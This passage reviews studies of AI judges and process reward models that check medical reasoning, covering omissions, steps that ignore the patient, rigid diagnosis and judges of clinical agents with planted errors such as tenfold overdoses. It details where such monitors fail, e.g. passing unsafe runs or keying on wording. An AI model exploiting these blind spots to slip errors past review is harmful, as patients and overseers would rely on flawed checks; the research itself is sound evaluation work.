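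Park and colleagues had 800 people recruited online each read one argument and answer whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also tested an AI judge with three different prompts. The generic prompt asked the same question. The taxonomy prompt defined the three kinds of error and asked which, if any, was present. The omission-targeted prompt also told the judge to check whether a necessary premise was missing.

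| Reader | False alarms on clean arguments | Omissions found | Contradictions found | Hallucinations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.5% | 39.4% | 69.0% | 66.3% |
| AI judge, generic prompt | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% |
| AI judge, taxonomy prompt | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| AI judge, omission-targeted prompt | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% |

People found omissions much less often than the other errors. Omissions also reduced their trust in the model only a little. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 3.23 for clean arguments, 2.86 for arguments with omissions and 2.33 for those with contradictions. In 27.5% of the trials with an omission, the reader missed the error and still reported high agreement or trust, about twice the rate for the other two errors. An appendix gives higher rates for omissions, so the exact figure is uncertain. Confident wording made people less likely to report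 an error of any kind, and the effect was largest for omissions.

Omissions were the hardest errors to find for all six models that Park and colleagues tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model found between 30% and 68% of omissions, compared with between 70% and 94% of contradictions. Models released since then may do better.

Asking a model to check the same argument again helped less than one might expect when the error was an omission. Park and colleagues gave a model 50 arguments with contradictions, 50 with hallucinations and 50 with omissions, and had it check each one five times. It found the contradictions in every call and the hallucinations in 95.6% of calls, but the omissions in only 28.4%. Over all five calls, it found only 21 of the 50 omissions (42.0%) at least once.

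If each call had an independent 28.4% chance of success, the model should have found far more of them at least once:

1 − (1 − 0.284)⁵ ≈ 81%

The gap between 81% and 42% means the misses cluster on particular arguments. The model found 21 of the omissions in about 3.4 of the five calls on average and never found the other 29. Park and colleagues describe the detection of omissions as unstable, but most of this pattern looks like a consistent blind spot. The same reviewer, run several times with the same prompt, would still miss many of the omissions.

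Changing the prompt made a much larger difference. With the same 20% rate of false alarms, the judge found 31% of omissions under the generic prompt and 79% under the taxonomy prompt. Much of its apparent inability to find omissions therefore came from not counting a gap as an error. This may also have affected the results in *MedPRMBench*, where the critics' instructions were closer to the generic prompt. Under the omission-targeted prompt, the judge found still more omissions, but it raised false alarms on half of the clean arguments and found fewer contradictions and hallucinations than under the taxonomy prompt.

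The 79% is probably somewhat inflated. Park and colleagues used an AI judge with the same definitions to confirm that each error they created was present, and they rewrote the arguments that failed. Omissions that such a judge would miss were therefore less likely to enter the test. A moral argument is also easier to check for gaps than a clinical one, because a reader can often tell from the argument itself that the verdict doesn't follow. Noticing the gap in chain B requires knowing that an infected knee can look like gout.

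### Why absence is hard for a language model

Language models have trouble noticing missing text even when they can see the complete original. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether a model can identify what was removed from a document. According to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), models given both the original and the edited version found inserted text with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when they had to find deleted text. The task was harder when there were fewer deletions, which suggests that a single missing safety check may be especially hard to find.

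One proposed explanation is that a language model interprets each word by weighing the other words in the text, a process called attention, and deleted words are not there to weigh. In support of this, models did substantially better in *AbsenceBench* when placeholders marked the gaps. A reviewer of clinical reasoning can't rely on placeholders, because whoever inserts them must already know what is missing.

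Fox and colleagues tested the same weakness in a medical setting. They studied AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, and AI judges, which compare the note with the transcript. The judges that did poorly included one that the researchers run commercially.

They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by one error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the transcript, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered fact. They then tested eight simple judge designs, which varied in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how many times it was asked. They measured how often the judges scored the flawed note below the one without the error, counting ties as half, so random guessing would give 50%. The judges did so in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

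In practice, a judge sees a single note with no clean version to compare it with, and the judges did worse under that condition. Those that gave a yes-or-no verdict and were told to check for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean notes. The instruction mostly made them more likely to flag any note. A better prompt helped much more in the study by Park and colleagues, probably because a short moral argument has few places for a gap, while a consultation contains dozens of facts that a note might lack. The eight designs also had no room to reason before answering. Judges based on a second family of models had some room to reason and found about 20% of the omissions with few false alarms, but they too were much better at finding additions and alterations.

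Fox and colleagues reasoned that if the trouble is having nothing to point at, a list of facts to look for should help. They tested this on 131 omission pairs that they had set aside:

- A judge that gave the note one overall score ranked 57% of the pairs correctly.
- The same judge with a list of the transcript's facts in its prompt, still giving one overall score, ranked 63% correctly.
- The original judge with room to reason at length, but no list, ranked 67% correctly.
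- A system that listed the facts and then decided for each one whether it was present or absent ranked 79% correctly.

The separate decisions mattered more than the list itself. They replace the open question "is anything missing?" with specific questions, such as "does the note record the penicillin allergy?", that a reviewer can answer by checking the text. Even so, among the methods that raised false alarms on no more than 10% of clean notes, the best caught only 36.9% of the notes with an omission, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%.

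A reviewer of reasoning chains has a harder task. The judges of clinical notes could draw their list from the transcript, which contains every fact the note might need, but no document lists the checks that the woman with the swollen knee requires. The reviewer has to build that list from her case and its own medical knowledge. If it leaves out infection, it can check every item on the list and still pass chain B.

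Omissions are common in notes written by AI scribes. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors. In their own audit of 565 notes from three commercial products, 31.3% had at least one confirmed failure, and the largest group of failures concerned allergies and medicines that were missing or wrongly recorded. These audits counted errors in notes, not injuries to patients, so they don't show how much harm omissions cause in medical advice. But a note that omits an allergy may later supply the patient details for a reasoning chain. If the chain omits the allergy too, a reviewer with no other record can flag that no allergy check is shown, but it can't detect that this patient has an allergy.

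Doctors may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. In an earlier experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. They missed most of both, so the result does not support relying on a quick human check.

### Are the labels fair?

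The low scores may also arise because the label is sometimes wrong when the reviewer is right. Clinicians don't write down every check they make. A doctor who has examined a knee and found no sign of infection may record only "gout flare", and a reader can't tell from those words whether the doctor made the check. This explanation is weaker for a chain of reasoning written by a model, which hasn't examined the patient and has only the information in the question. But physicians who label such chains still follow their own habits in deciding what needs to be stated.

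Reasonable doctors could disagree about the CT scan case. Zheng and colleagues treat it as an error to scan the woman without repeating her kidney test. Yet her result was normal three months earlier, and a clot in the lungs can kill quickly. Some doctors would presumably scan her at once and regard the repeat test as a needless delay.

Studies also show directly that people and models disagree about omissions. When Park and colleagues had two annotators check their clean arguments, most of the disagreements were about whether something was missing or merely implicit. Two AI judges differed over the same kind of case. Fox and colleagues asked two leading models to grade how much various clinical details mattered, and the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18). Two models given a written grading guide reached 0.66, but they were a different pair grading a different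 set of details. A physician on the team then graded ten missing facts that the team's system had called critical. Without seeing the system's grades, the physician called only one of them critical, then raised this to six after reviewing the context more fully. The physician still considered all ten clinically relevant.

Disputed labels can't fully explain the missed omissions, however. Fox and colleagues removed a fact from each note themselves, so they knew what was missing. They counted an omission as critical only if two models from different companies both graded it critical. On these critical omissions, the best of the eight simple designs ranked only 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 94% for additions and alterations. In *Critical or Compliant?*, a better definition in the prompt raised detection from 31% to 79% without raising false alarms on clean arguments, which could not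 have happened if the omission labels had been arbitrary.

For *MedPRMBench*, it is unclear how much each of the two explanations contributes. Training on chains with safety errors greatly improved the PRM's recall for them, so those labels must follow some consistent pattern. Physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps overall, but this figure does not show how often they agreed about omissions. Zheng and colleagues' public data include the physicians' first answers, including those for the 1,000 cases that two physicians labelled separately, so other researchers could calculate agreement for each error type. If physicians agree much less often about skipped prerequisites than about faulty calculations, some of the PRM's misses on prerequisites reflect disagreement about what a chain has to state.

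## Why steps that do not fit the patient are accepted

A context error gives a reviewer more evidence than an omitted check does. In chain A of the gout case, step 2 names the drug, and the question includes the patient's warfarin use and low eGFR, which make that drug a bad choice. A reviewer may still accept the step because the rule behind it is true.

### Matching a rule to a patient

To flag step 2, a reviewer has to find the facts about this patient that limit the rule. The step mentions only gout and naproxen, and a reviewer that considers only those will conclude that the drug suits the disease. The question lists her warfarin and eGFR alongside her age and swollen knee, without marking which details matter.

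The reviewer also has to recall the exceptions for poor kidney function and for warfarin, then apply the rule and its exceptions to the patient. "NSAIDs are first-line for gout" and "NSAIDs are risky with warfarin" are both true, so a reviewer that looks only for false statements has no reason to object to either.

Relevant facts are harder to find in longer records. The questions in *MedPRMBench* are only about a paragraph long. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) used health records from north-west England in which the average adult had 1,010 recorded events.

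The prompts for the critics in *MedPRMBench* also did little to encourage comparing each step with the patient's details. They told the critics to judge each step independently and didn't mention contradictions with those details, although Zheng and colleagues count these as errors. A capable model may make the comparison anyway, but a critic that followed the instructions literally could pass step 2 of chain A.

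### Replacing the patient

Zheng and colleagues tested how strongly their trained PRM depends on the question. They replaced each question with an unrelated one from the same source, with the same number of answer options and a similar length, and left both chains unchanged. A chain about gout might follow a question about a child with seizures. The PRM then rescored every step. The main analysis covers 6,488 of the 6,500 questions because the other 12 had no replacement close enough in length.

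| Steps | Number | Same verdict after the swap | Average change in P(+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All steps | 113,610 | 96.68% | 0.039 |
| All steps in corrupted chains | about 59,000 | 95.44% | 0.050 |
| Context errors | 1,261 | 96.59% | 0.042 |
| Safety errors | 1,888 | 92.69% | 0.052 |

The PRM reached the same verdict on 96.68% of all steps, even though they now concerned the wrong patient.

The figure for context errors reveals little about whether the PRM considers the patient, even though it may seem the most relevant here. A step that was wrong for the original patient will usually be wrong for an unrelated one too. For example, if a step applies a rule about children to a 37-year-old man, and the swap replaces him with a 60-year-old woman, a careful reviewer should flag the step both times. A reviewer that ignores the patient and reacts only to the wording could do the same. A verdict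 also counts as unchanged if the PRM missed the error both times.

Correct steps are more informative, because many of them should become wrong when attached to a different patient. For example, step 2 of chain B reads "Her kidney function and her warfarin make an NSAID a poor choice." This is false for a patient with healthy kidneys who takes no warfarin, and a reviewer that compares the step with the question should flag it. Most steps in the test are correct, so the overall figure reflects how the PRM handled cases like this.

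Based on the published figures, the PRM also accepted an estimated 98% of the steps in clean chains after the swap, even though those steps belonged to another patient's case. About 109,800 of the 113,610 verdicts stayed the same, and about 56,300 of those were in corrupted chains. That leaves roughly 53,500 unchanged verdicts on the 54,600 steps in clean chains, or 98%. Nearly all of these were acceptances, because the PRM had raised a false alarm in only 2.0% of clean chains before the swap.

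Zheng and colleagues warn against reading these figures as error rates. No physician labelled the swapped cases, and an unrelated question can make a whole chain incoherent, so there is no correct verdict to compare with. Some steps should also pass whoever the patient is, such as step 3 of chain B, which says that a short course of an oral corticosteroid is a recognised treatment for a gout flare. Nobody has counted how many verdicts should have changed, but a share as low as 2% would be surprising for the clean chains, since they are mostly about why a particular patient has one disease and not another.

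Another of their results avoids part of this problem. They measured how well the PRM's scores separate the steps that were originally wrong from those that were originally correct, using AUROC. This is the chance that the reviewer ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The PRM's AUROC was 0.978 with the right question and 0.964 with an unrelated one. In corrupted chains alone, it fell from 0.952 to 0.934. Zheng and colleagues treat this purely as a diagnostic, since the original labels no longer apply to the swapped cases. But the small drop still suggests that the original question contributed very little to the original verdicts.

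The PRM may still get much of its information about the patient from the chain itself, since chains often repeat the patient's details, as step 2 of chain B does. That would let it catch a step that clashes with something earlier in the chain, but it would not help with chain A, where neither step mentions the warfarin or the eGFR. The PRM would also be relying on the chain's account of the patient, which may be wrong.

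The training data may explain some of this. The PRM was trained on 6,870 questions, each paired with one correct and one corrupted chain. The data included no sound chains attached to the wrong patient, so little besides the planted errors would have taught the PRM to check that a chain and a question belong together. Adding mismatched pairs to the training data could show whether the weakness is easy to remove.

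Verdicts on safety errors changed about twice as often as verdicts on context errors. One possible reason is that the danger in a safety error often depends on the patient. High-dose NSAIDs are a grave mistake for someone on warfarin and a smaller one for most other people, so a reviewer that reads the question should sometimes change its verdict when the warfarin is removed from it. But it may instead be that more of the PRM's scores for safety errors were close to the threshold, where a small change can alter the verdict. The published figures don't show how many verdicts changed in each direction, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

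### What the trained reviewer may be detecting

The swap results are hard to reconcile with the PRM's performance on context errors. Its code-attributed recall is 81.0% for context errors, well above the 68.8% for safety errors. If the PRM makes so little use of the question, it must find most context errors in some other way.

One possible reason reviewers accept these steps is how the steps are worded. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on isolated steps, so it could not take the patient into account. It still reached an AUROC of 0.752 and a PRMScore of 67.6% on 7,778 matched steps.

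In the example of the man with jaw pain, the wording alone may reveal the error. The corrupted step begins "In pediatric and adolescent patients", although he is 37. A reviewer could flag it by comparing the ages, but it could also have learned that sentences of this form tend to be wrong. The models that wrote the errors had to apply knowledge from another population, and naming that population is a natural way to do so.

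Another printed chain contains a wrong step of the same form, which claims that in patients from North Africa living in hot climates, sweating commonly triggers a rare skin reaction to water. This patient does come from North Africa. A reviewer that had learned to reject sentences of this form would flag both steps without comparing either with the patient.

A reviewer should catch a made-up test result by checking the question and finding that the result isn't there. The PRM catches 86.4% of errors involving invented information, but it probably detects many of them in some other way. After the swap, most of the test results and symptoms cited in the clean chains were also missing from the question, and the PRM accepted nearly all of those steps. In the printed example, the invented finding is something an X-ray "reportedly showed", an odd phrase in a chain that is supposed to draw on the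 patient's own records.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the PRM may not use the same cues as the classifier. The PRM separates correct from wrong steps much better than the classifier, though on a different selection of steps, so it must use more than single words. It can compare a step with the steps around it and apply medical knowledge. Some corrupted steps are false for every patient, or contain a second error that is easier to see.

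A better test would change only the patient details that determine whether a step is appropriate. If the woman in the gout case had healthy kidneys and took no warfarin, the drug chosen in step 2 of chain A would be reasonable, although the chain would still need to rule out infection. With that check added in both cases, a reviewer that reads the patient's details should flag step 2 in the original case and accept it in the altered one. A reviewer that reacts only to the step's wording would give the same verdict both times. Zheng and colleagues report no such test, but other researchers have used the same idea to test how models make diagnoses.

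### When a familiar case changes

People who know a method that works often keep using it after the problem has changed, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models for this effect using 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The two cases in each pair are nearly the same, but the second replaces the few details that distinguish the original disease from its closest alternative, so the correct diagnosis changes.

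They then counted how often a model that had diagnosed the original case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered one.

| Model | Original case right | Both cases right | Kept the old diagnosis, if the original was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |

When GPT-5 had solved the original case, it reached the new diagnosis only about 29% of the time (15.8 out of 54.3). It kept the old diagnosis 52% of the time and gave another answer the remaining 19%. Newer models have since replaced all three models.

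In more than 35% of its errors, GPT-5 completely ignored the details that should have decided the diagnosis. In the others, it acknowledged them but either analysed them too little or explained them away in favor of the old diagnosis. Similarly, a reviewer of chain A might never notice the warfarin, or might notice it and still decide that a first-line drug must be acceptable.

Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models are more prone to this effect because they have learned the usual patterns too well. Their results give this only weak support. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the old diagnosis more often than many weaker models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it less often than several of those weaker models, and the worst result (66.1%) came from a medical model, Baichuan-M2-32B. GPT-5 also solved both cases more often than any other model tested on its own.

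The researchers deliberately chose hard cases, keeping only those in which the two diagnoses had been almost equally probable in the source data. Even the best of these models solved little more than half of the original cases, so rigid reasoning is probably less common in ordinary ones. Faulty test material is unlikely to explain the result, because four physicians examined 1,500 of the pairs and found 96.1% acceptable.

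The researchers also used models to review the altered cases. They showed GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each case with its new diagnosis, and kept the pair only if at least two of them agreed that the diagnosis was right. So at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini approved every pair that was kept. Yet when they had to make the diagnosis themselves, both usually stayed with the old one. It seems that models can often recognise that the details support a diagnosis once someone names it, even if they would not have thought of it.

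A reviewer of a flawed chain of reasoning is in a harder position than a diagnostician, because the chain already names the familiar diagnosis. If the chain argues for that diagnosis and most of the case fits, it gives the reviewer a reason to agree. *MedEinst* tests only diagnosis, so it is still unknown whether reviewers are more likely than diagnosticians to stick with the familiar diagnosis.

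A simpler alteration also reduced accuracy sharply in an experiment by Bedi and colleagues, cited by Normand and colleagues. The experiment changed questions in the style of the US licensing examination so that the correct answer became "None of the above". In one instance, accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. The medical content was still familiar, but recognising the usual answer was no longer enough to answer correctly.

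### Combining several facts

A model can know every relevant fact and still fail to put them together. *Compartmentalised Agentic Reasoning for Clinical NLI* (Jullien, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell if a short clinical text supported a statement, contradicted it or left it open. The 80 test items cover four types of reasoning. One of them, compositional grounding, resembles the problem of context errors. The statement's truth depends on a combination of factors, such as the drug, dose, diagnosis, schedule and patient, and considering any one alone gives the wrong answer.

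In one item, an elderly patient with chronic lymphocytic leukemia receives fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug, at 120 mg per square metre of body surface every day for 14 days. The statement to be judged is that this treatment should bring about remission and prolong survival. DeepSeek-R1, reasoning freely, accepted the statement because fludarabine is a recognised drug for this leukemia. But the standard dose is 25 mg per square metre a day for five days. The patient would receive nearly five times the daily dose for almost three times as long, which would be severely toxic.

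The mistake has the same form as the one in step 2 of chain A, where the reasoning ends once the drug is found to suit the disease. The two categories still differ, because a dose like this would be wrong for practically anyone, while naproxen is a reasonable choice for many people with gout.

When four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) reasoned freely, they answered between 0% and 26% of the compositional items correctly. Random guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right, so the models were consistently drawn to the wrong answer rather than merely uncertain. In earlier work, members of the same team found that models could usually state the relevant clinical facts when asked directly, which suggests that the difficulty lies in applying them.

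Jullien and colleagues built a system, CARENLI, in which one model identifies the type of reasoning, another answers, and a third, the verifier, checks the answer. The verifier does much the same job as a reviewer. They report that it was right 98–100% of the time on causal claims (whether a treatment really caused an outcome) but only 20–60% of the time on compositional grounding. The results they tabulate are different:

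| Type of reasoning | Verifier accuracy, full system | Verifier accuracy when the system was told the type |
|---|---|---|
| Judging causal claims | 60–98% | 75–95% |
| Combining several clinical factors | 16–49% | 25–90% |
| Weighing conflicting evidence | 64–80% | 60–80% |
| Judging risk | 47–81% | 60–100% |

A more serious problem is that, for every model and every type of reasoning, the verifier's tabulated accuracy is identical to the accuracy of the answers it checked. This seems more likely to be a copying error in the table than a sign that the verifier approved everything. Approving everything would produce the same pattern, because the verifier would be right only when the answer was right, but the system revised between 22% and 35% of the compositional answers, which implies that the verifier objected to some of them. In either case, these figures are poor evidence of how well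 a model can detect a faulty combination in somebody else's reasoning.

The evidence about the models' own answers is sounder, though it comes from older models and only 20 compositional items written from templates. It supports the idea that models tend to treat a match between drug and disease as enough.

### Medication reviews for real patients

Normand and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, the coded health records of NHS patients and asked it to identify problems with their medicines and propose what to do. The model had no access to guidelines or drug references. An experienced clinician then assessed its output for 277 patients.

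The model was much better at detecting that a patient had a problem than at identifying the problem and what to do about it. It flagged all 206 patients who had a problem and correctly cleared 59 of the 71 who did not, but its output was fully correct for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

The researchers sorted the failures by cause and found 178 of them, in 148 patients:

| Cause | Failures |
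|---|---|
| Too much confidence when the situation was uncertain | 51 |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it for the patient | 49 |
| Misunderstanding how care works in practice in the UK | 30 |
| Factual errors | 25 |
| Unsafe ways of carrying out a sensible change | 23 |

The 49 failures to adjust a guideline are close to context errors as *MedPRMBench* defines them. One concerned an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and documented frailty. She had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines nine months earlier, and the model recommended restarting all four. Guidelines support these drugs for her conditions, and the advice might have suited a younger patient. But the clinician judged it inappropriate for someone so frail, because treatment at that stage usually aims to relieve symptoms.

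Some of the 30 misunderstandings about UK practice also fit the definition, which covers the setting as well as the patient. One woman was prescribed 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, because her intended dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount. The model took this for an accidental duplication and advised stopping the smaller tablet. A rule against duplicate prescriptions is sensible in general, but applying it here would have cut her dose by a third.

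Only 25 of the 178 failures were factual errors. This agrees with the finding of Jullien and colleagues that models often have the knowledge but don't apply it. The split is tentative, because the researchers devised the categories after reading the failures, and another team might have defined them differently. It also may not hold for much smaller models such as the PRM in *MedPRMBench*, where missing knowledge probably causes more of the errors.

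Scores were also lower for more complicated patients. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for patients taking up to four medicines and 0.65 for those taking 15 or more. This is consistent with combining facts being the hard part, since every extra medicine or illness adds possible exceptions. But age, number of medicines and number of long-term conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores, so much of the difficulty must come from something else.

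More reasoning did not reliably help. In a separate comparison with an automated scorer, the same model scored 0.459 at medium reasoning effort and 0.435 at high effort, where it raised more false alarms.

A clinician judged that 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm if someone had followed the advice without checking it, and 43.5% only mild harm. One could have caused severe harm because the model advised stopping the heart drug verapamil at once, without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate. Normand and colleagues caution that changes to long-term medicines may carry less risk than emergency decisions, so these proportions may not apply to a case such as the infected knee.

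The researchers deliberately included many complicated patients, so the success rate is not an estimate for the whole population. The rate may also overstate the model's performance, because the clinician saw the model's output while assessing each patient, which makes it easier to agree with a plausible suggestion. The model wrote its own recommendations, so the study doesn't directly measure how often the model would accept the same mistakes in a chain of reasoning written by someone else.

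Missing information may explain some of the failures. The model saw only coded entries, without the free-text notes in which a doctor might explain why a patient stopped a medicine or what the patient wanted from treatment. Normand and colleagues suggest that richer records would help. However, the clinician worked from the same coded entries and still recognised that an 80-year-old with documented frailty should not restart four drugs at once.

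## What improves detection, and at what cost

A developer can always raise a reviewer's recall by making it flag more steps, but this also produces more false alarms. It is harder to make the reviewer better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. Researchers have tried changing the training data, the information the reviewer sees, its instructions and the number of reviewers. Some researchers report only the gains, so any drawbacks are unknown.

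### Training on the errors that matter

Zheng and colleagues tested how much their PRM learns about an error type from examples of that type. For safety errors, they removed all 1,420 training questions whose corrupted chains contained a safety error and trained a new model on the other 5,450. Comparing this model with the original PRM would have been misleading because it also had less training data, so they trained a control model on the same number of questions. The control's training set kept nearly all the safety errors and left out other questions of similar source, severity, chain length and number of errors.

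They did the same for four other error types. These are the revised version's results, in percentage points. A positive number means the figure was higher for the model that kept the examples.

| Examples kept in training | Recall for that type | Clean chains with a false alarm | PRMScore | AUROC in the chain slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (R-5) | +20.21 | +1.57 | +0.57 | +0.20 |
| Contradicting evidence (R-1) | +10.09 | +1.32 | +0.16 | +0.03 |
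| Prerequisite (E-1) | +7.38 | +1.29 | −0.01 | +0.55 |
| Confusing the order of events (R-7) | +6.11 | +0.35 | −0.37 | +0.11 |
| Contradicting an earlier step (R-2) | −2.61 | +0.48 | −0.29 | +0.01 |

With the safety examples, the PRM caught about 384 more of the 1,900 safety errors in the test set and falsely flagged about 102 more of the 6,500 clean chains. That is nearly four extra errors caught for each extra false alarm. For prerequisite errors, the ratio was about one to one (83 extra errors caught and 84 extra false alarms). Both ratios would be worse in practice, because half the chains in the test set are corrupted and real errors are probably rarer.

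PRMScore barely moved in any of these comparisons. A developer who looked only at that number would conclude that the prerequisite examples were useless.

A stricter threshold for accepting steps might have achieved some of the gain without new safety examples. For safety errors, recall rose by 20 points, but AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, rose by only 0.20 points. The model trained without safety examples had therefore probably already ranked many safety errors as more suspicious than most correct steps, but not suspicious enough to flag. This is only an inference, since safety errors make up just over a third of the wrong steps in the slice.

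Zheng and colleagues ran no such comparison for context errors. More examples of the same kind might only train the PRM to recognize more of the wording that signals these errors. Pairs of cases in which the step stays the same and only the patient changes would probably work better, because the PRM could not tell them apart by the step's wording alone.

Examples from other fields seem to be a poor substitute for clinical ones. The best mathematical process reward model (PRM) that Zheng and colleagues tested caught only 31.7% of the wrong steps in corrupted chains, compared with 75.7% for their own PRM. The two models accepted almost the same share of correct steps (94.5% and 95.2%). Their PRM had an advantage, since the same process produced its training errors and the test errors.

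### Having physicians check the labels

Zheng and colleagues also trained the PRM on the data as it stood before the physicians reviewed it. They trained each version three times, from different random starting points, and averaged the results.

| Training data | Recall | Correct-step acceptance in corrupted chains | Clean chains with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without physician review | 70.1% | 96.3% | 5.6% |
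| With physician review | 76.7% | 94.3% | 2.1% |

Physician review raised recall by 6.55 points and cut the share of clean chains with a false alarm by more than half. In corrupted chains, it also raised AUROC by 0.82 points, so the PRM ranked steps better as well as flagging more of them. The only loss was that the PRM accepted slightly fewer of the correct steps in corrupted chains.

Physicians had also reviewed the test set labels, following the same procedure. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning what these physicians count as an error, and that part would carry over less well to a hospital with different practices. The review also took a great deal of the physicians' time.

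### Looking up medical knowledge

A reviewer that lacks a medical fact could look it up. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a process reward model (PRM). A language model judges each step of a reasoning chain using documents retrieved from medical knowledge bases, including clinical guidelines, and its judgments become the PRM's training labels.

A common alternative is to score a step by having a model continue the chain from it many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Yun and colleagues object that this undervalues sound early steps that happen to be followed by a mistake. Judging each step against documents avoids the problem. According to Zheng and colleagues, Yun and colleagues reported more than 80% accuracy on MedQA with 8-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards. But that figure measures right answers, and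 a process reward model (PRM) can help a model reach right answers without judging single steps well.

On the revised *MedPRMBench*, the released Med-PRM model caught 83.8% of wrong steps but accepted only 39.9% of correct ones. The way the two systems work suggests some possible reasons:

- **The threshold.** A PRM that helps choose among answers needs only to score better chains higher than worse ones. Its scores may be too low overall for a fixed threshold of 0.5, even if their order is sensible.
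- **Missing documents.** The task in *MedPRMBench* supplies a question and a chain. If the model had no guideline passages to consult, it may have treated steps as wrong because it saw no support for them.
- **Gaps in the documents.** A judge that relies on retrieved text may reject a true statement that the text doesn't cover, and a PRM trained on its verdicts would learn to do the same.

Looking up guidelines could help with both chains in the gout case, but only if the system uses the right search terms. A search for "NSAIDs for gout" would find the NICE recommendation, and chain A would appear well supported. The search would have to include the woman's kidney disease to find KDIGO's preference for other drugs. A search for "prednisolone for gout" would find support for chain B too. The warning about infection is in guidance on hot, swollen joints, so the system would have to search for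 the symptom instead of the diagnosis already made in the chain.

Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Verification*, used a different source, SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology that defines medical concepts and lists their synonyms. Their system checks the answer options of multiple-choice questions:

1. A model writes out its reasoning about all the options without choosing one.
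2. It then judges each option separately against this reasoning, as true, false or unknown.
3. For every option marked unknown, the system looks up definitions in SNOMED CT.
4. The model judges all the options again with the definitions added.

On 1,000 questions with 3,996 options, GPT-5.5 judged 87.8% of options correctly from its own knowledge, 92.0% after writing out its reasoning and 96.2% after the lookup. DeepSeek-R1 went from 84.3% to 91.1% and then 93.4%.

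Ranjan and colleagues attribute the last gain mainly to SNOMED CT. As evidence, they report that accuracy rose by only 0.2 points when they repeated the final step without the definitions on 100 questions. But their counts for GPT-5.5 fit this explanation poorly. The model marked 95 options as unknown and eventually got 64 of them right, whereas a gain of 4.2 points amounts to about 168 options. Most of the gain must have come from options that already had a verdict, for which the system looked up nothing. The final prompt may have helped, since it shows all the options together and tells the model that exactly one is correct, a hint that a reviewer of reasoning chains doesn't have.

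The method is also poorly suited to safety errors. SNOMED CT does not contain treatment guidelines, and Ranjan and colleagues found that the system still got some questions about managing patients wrong. The lookup also starts only when the model flags its own uncertainty, so it probably won't start for chain B if the reviewer has not considered infection.

### Showing the reviewer the patient's record

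Facts about the patient can improve detection more than general medical knowledge does. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested six open-weight models as judges of AI agents that look up results and place orders in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 flawed copies of 193 correct runs, inserting one error into each copy, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check.

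The main measure was discrimination, the share of flawed runs that a judge flags minus the share of their correct counterparts that it flags. A judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. These are the averages for the six judges:

| What the judge sees | Discrimination when the error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination when it changes the answer | Correct runs flagged |
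|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the data returned by the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |
| All of this, with a safety checklist | 0.83 | 0.65 | 6% |

Giving the judges the returned data made them much better at detecting errors and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. Without the data, the record showed that an agent had ordered potassium but not whether the patient's potassium was low, so a judge had to guess whether the order was appropriate.

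Showing the judge the agent's own reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered discrimination by 0.18 for errors in which the agent misreported a value from the record. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had wrongly passed a run. In nine of them, the judge noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe. A reviewer of reasoning chains has to read the reasoning, but it could extract the relevant facts from the record first, before the reasoning can influence its judgment. Ghafouri did not test whether this would help.

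Medical training did not help either. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored 0.73, compared with 0.81 for the general model. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while every other judge caught all nine.

### Comparing the chain with an expert's reasoning

If an expert has already written out the reasoning for a case, the AI reviewer can check whether a chain of reasoning contains the same steps. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 difficult medical questions. Two physicians independently wrote the reasoning steps for each question, and a third settled any disagreement.

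The judge, GPT-4o-mini, received the question, a model's reasoning and one of the expert steps at a time. It had to decide whether the reasoning supported that step. The score is the share of expert steps that it found:

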